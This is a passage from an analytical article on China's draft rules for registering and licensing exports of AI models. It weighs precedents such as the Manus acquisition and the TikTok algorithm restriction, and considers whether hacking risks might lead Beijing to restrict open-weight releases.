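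The ministries may also have been concerned mainly with company sales. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. Two of the three triggers listed in the registration rule are a transfer of ownership and a change to foreign control, which closely match the Manus deal but do not describe an open release.

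Several facts support the more worrying reading. In the summer talks, officials considered keeping the most capable models inside China. The draft's tests single out the largest and highest-ranked models, which such a policy would need to identify. The ministry says registration is meant to guard against potential export risks as well as to show how much technology companies want to export.

The promise of automatic licences may also be easy to withdraw. The ministry says it will keep adjusting the catalogue. The example it gives is removing outdated technologies, but it can also add items or tighten conditions.

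China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. The update didn't name TikTok, just as the new draft doesn't name Moonshot, but it meant that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm along with the app.

That precedent is stronger evidence of what the catalogue can do than of what the government intends. In 2020 Beijing wanted to keep an American buyer from getting a Chinese company's technology, and it may see a free public download differently. As Webster argues, the government can already stop a release without the catalogue. The draft would give officials advance notice of large releases and a regular procedure for blocking one, so they would no longer have to improvise.

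The two readings are therefore compatible. Officials can process filings automatically for years and still refuse one when a model alarms them. The best evidence of a change would be a licence that takes weeks instead of days, or a final text that lets officials deny the automatic route without giving a reason. More companies registering would be very weak evidence, since filing costs almost nothing and a company unsure whether its model is restricted will probably file anyway.

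### Which risks would move Beijing

Webster doubts the common suggestion that China will close its models once dissidents can use them to organise against the Communist Party. Chinese internet platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights. Someone could run an altered model privately, but the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the user would still have to reach the public through monitored platforms. Webster adds that discontent strong enough to overwhelm this system would threaten the Party with or without AI.

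He considers hacking a much more plausible trigger. Open models could eventually become good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests, and the government might then decide that control matters more than the benefits of release. Those benefits are political as well as commercial, because widely used Chinese models can win goodwill for China, and cheap ones undercut the American companies that chip controls are supposed to protect.

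Webster wrote in August that the balance had not yet shifted in favor of restricting releases, and pointed to American and British tests in which Chinese models were well behind. His article came out three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and before anyone could download it. GLM-5.3's test results soon made the argument that Chinese models were too weak to worry about less convincing. The Chinese government still let Z.ai publish the weights. Either it considered that level of ability acceptable, or it had no procedure ready and didn't want to intervene without one.

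The October draft suggests that officials had started to take hacking more seriously. The ministry warns that AI-driven malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could endanger national security if non-state groups got hold of it. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could speed up cyberattacks, and had led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. The ministry's explanation of the AI items doesn't mention biological weapons, the danger that most concerned Meta and OpenAI. The draft prohibits some exports of technology involving disease-causing microbes, but lists them under biomedicine.

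An attack on a foreign country might not change the policy. The draft still offered open releases automatic licences, though it came only weeks after break-ins at South Korean banks that reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The break-ins can't explain why the ministries wrote the draft, because officials had begun work on it in the first half of the year. Beijing would have a much stronger reason to act if someone used a Chinese open model against a Chinese power grid or ministry.
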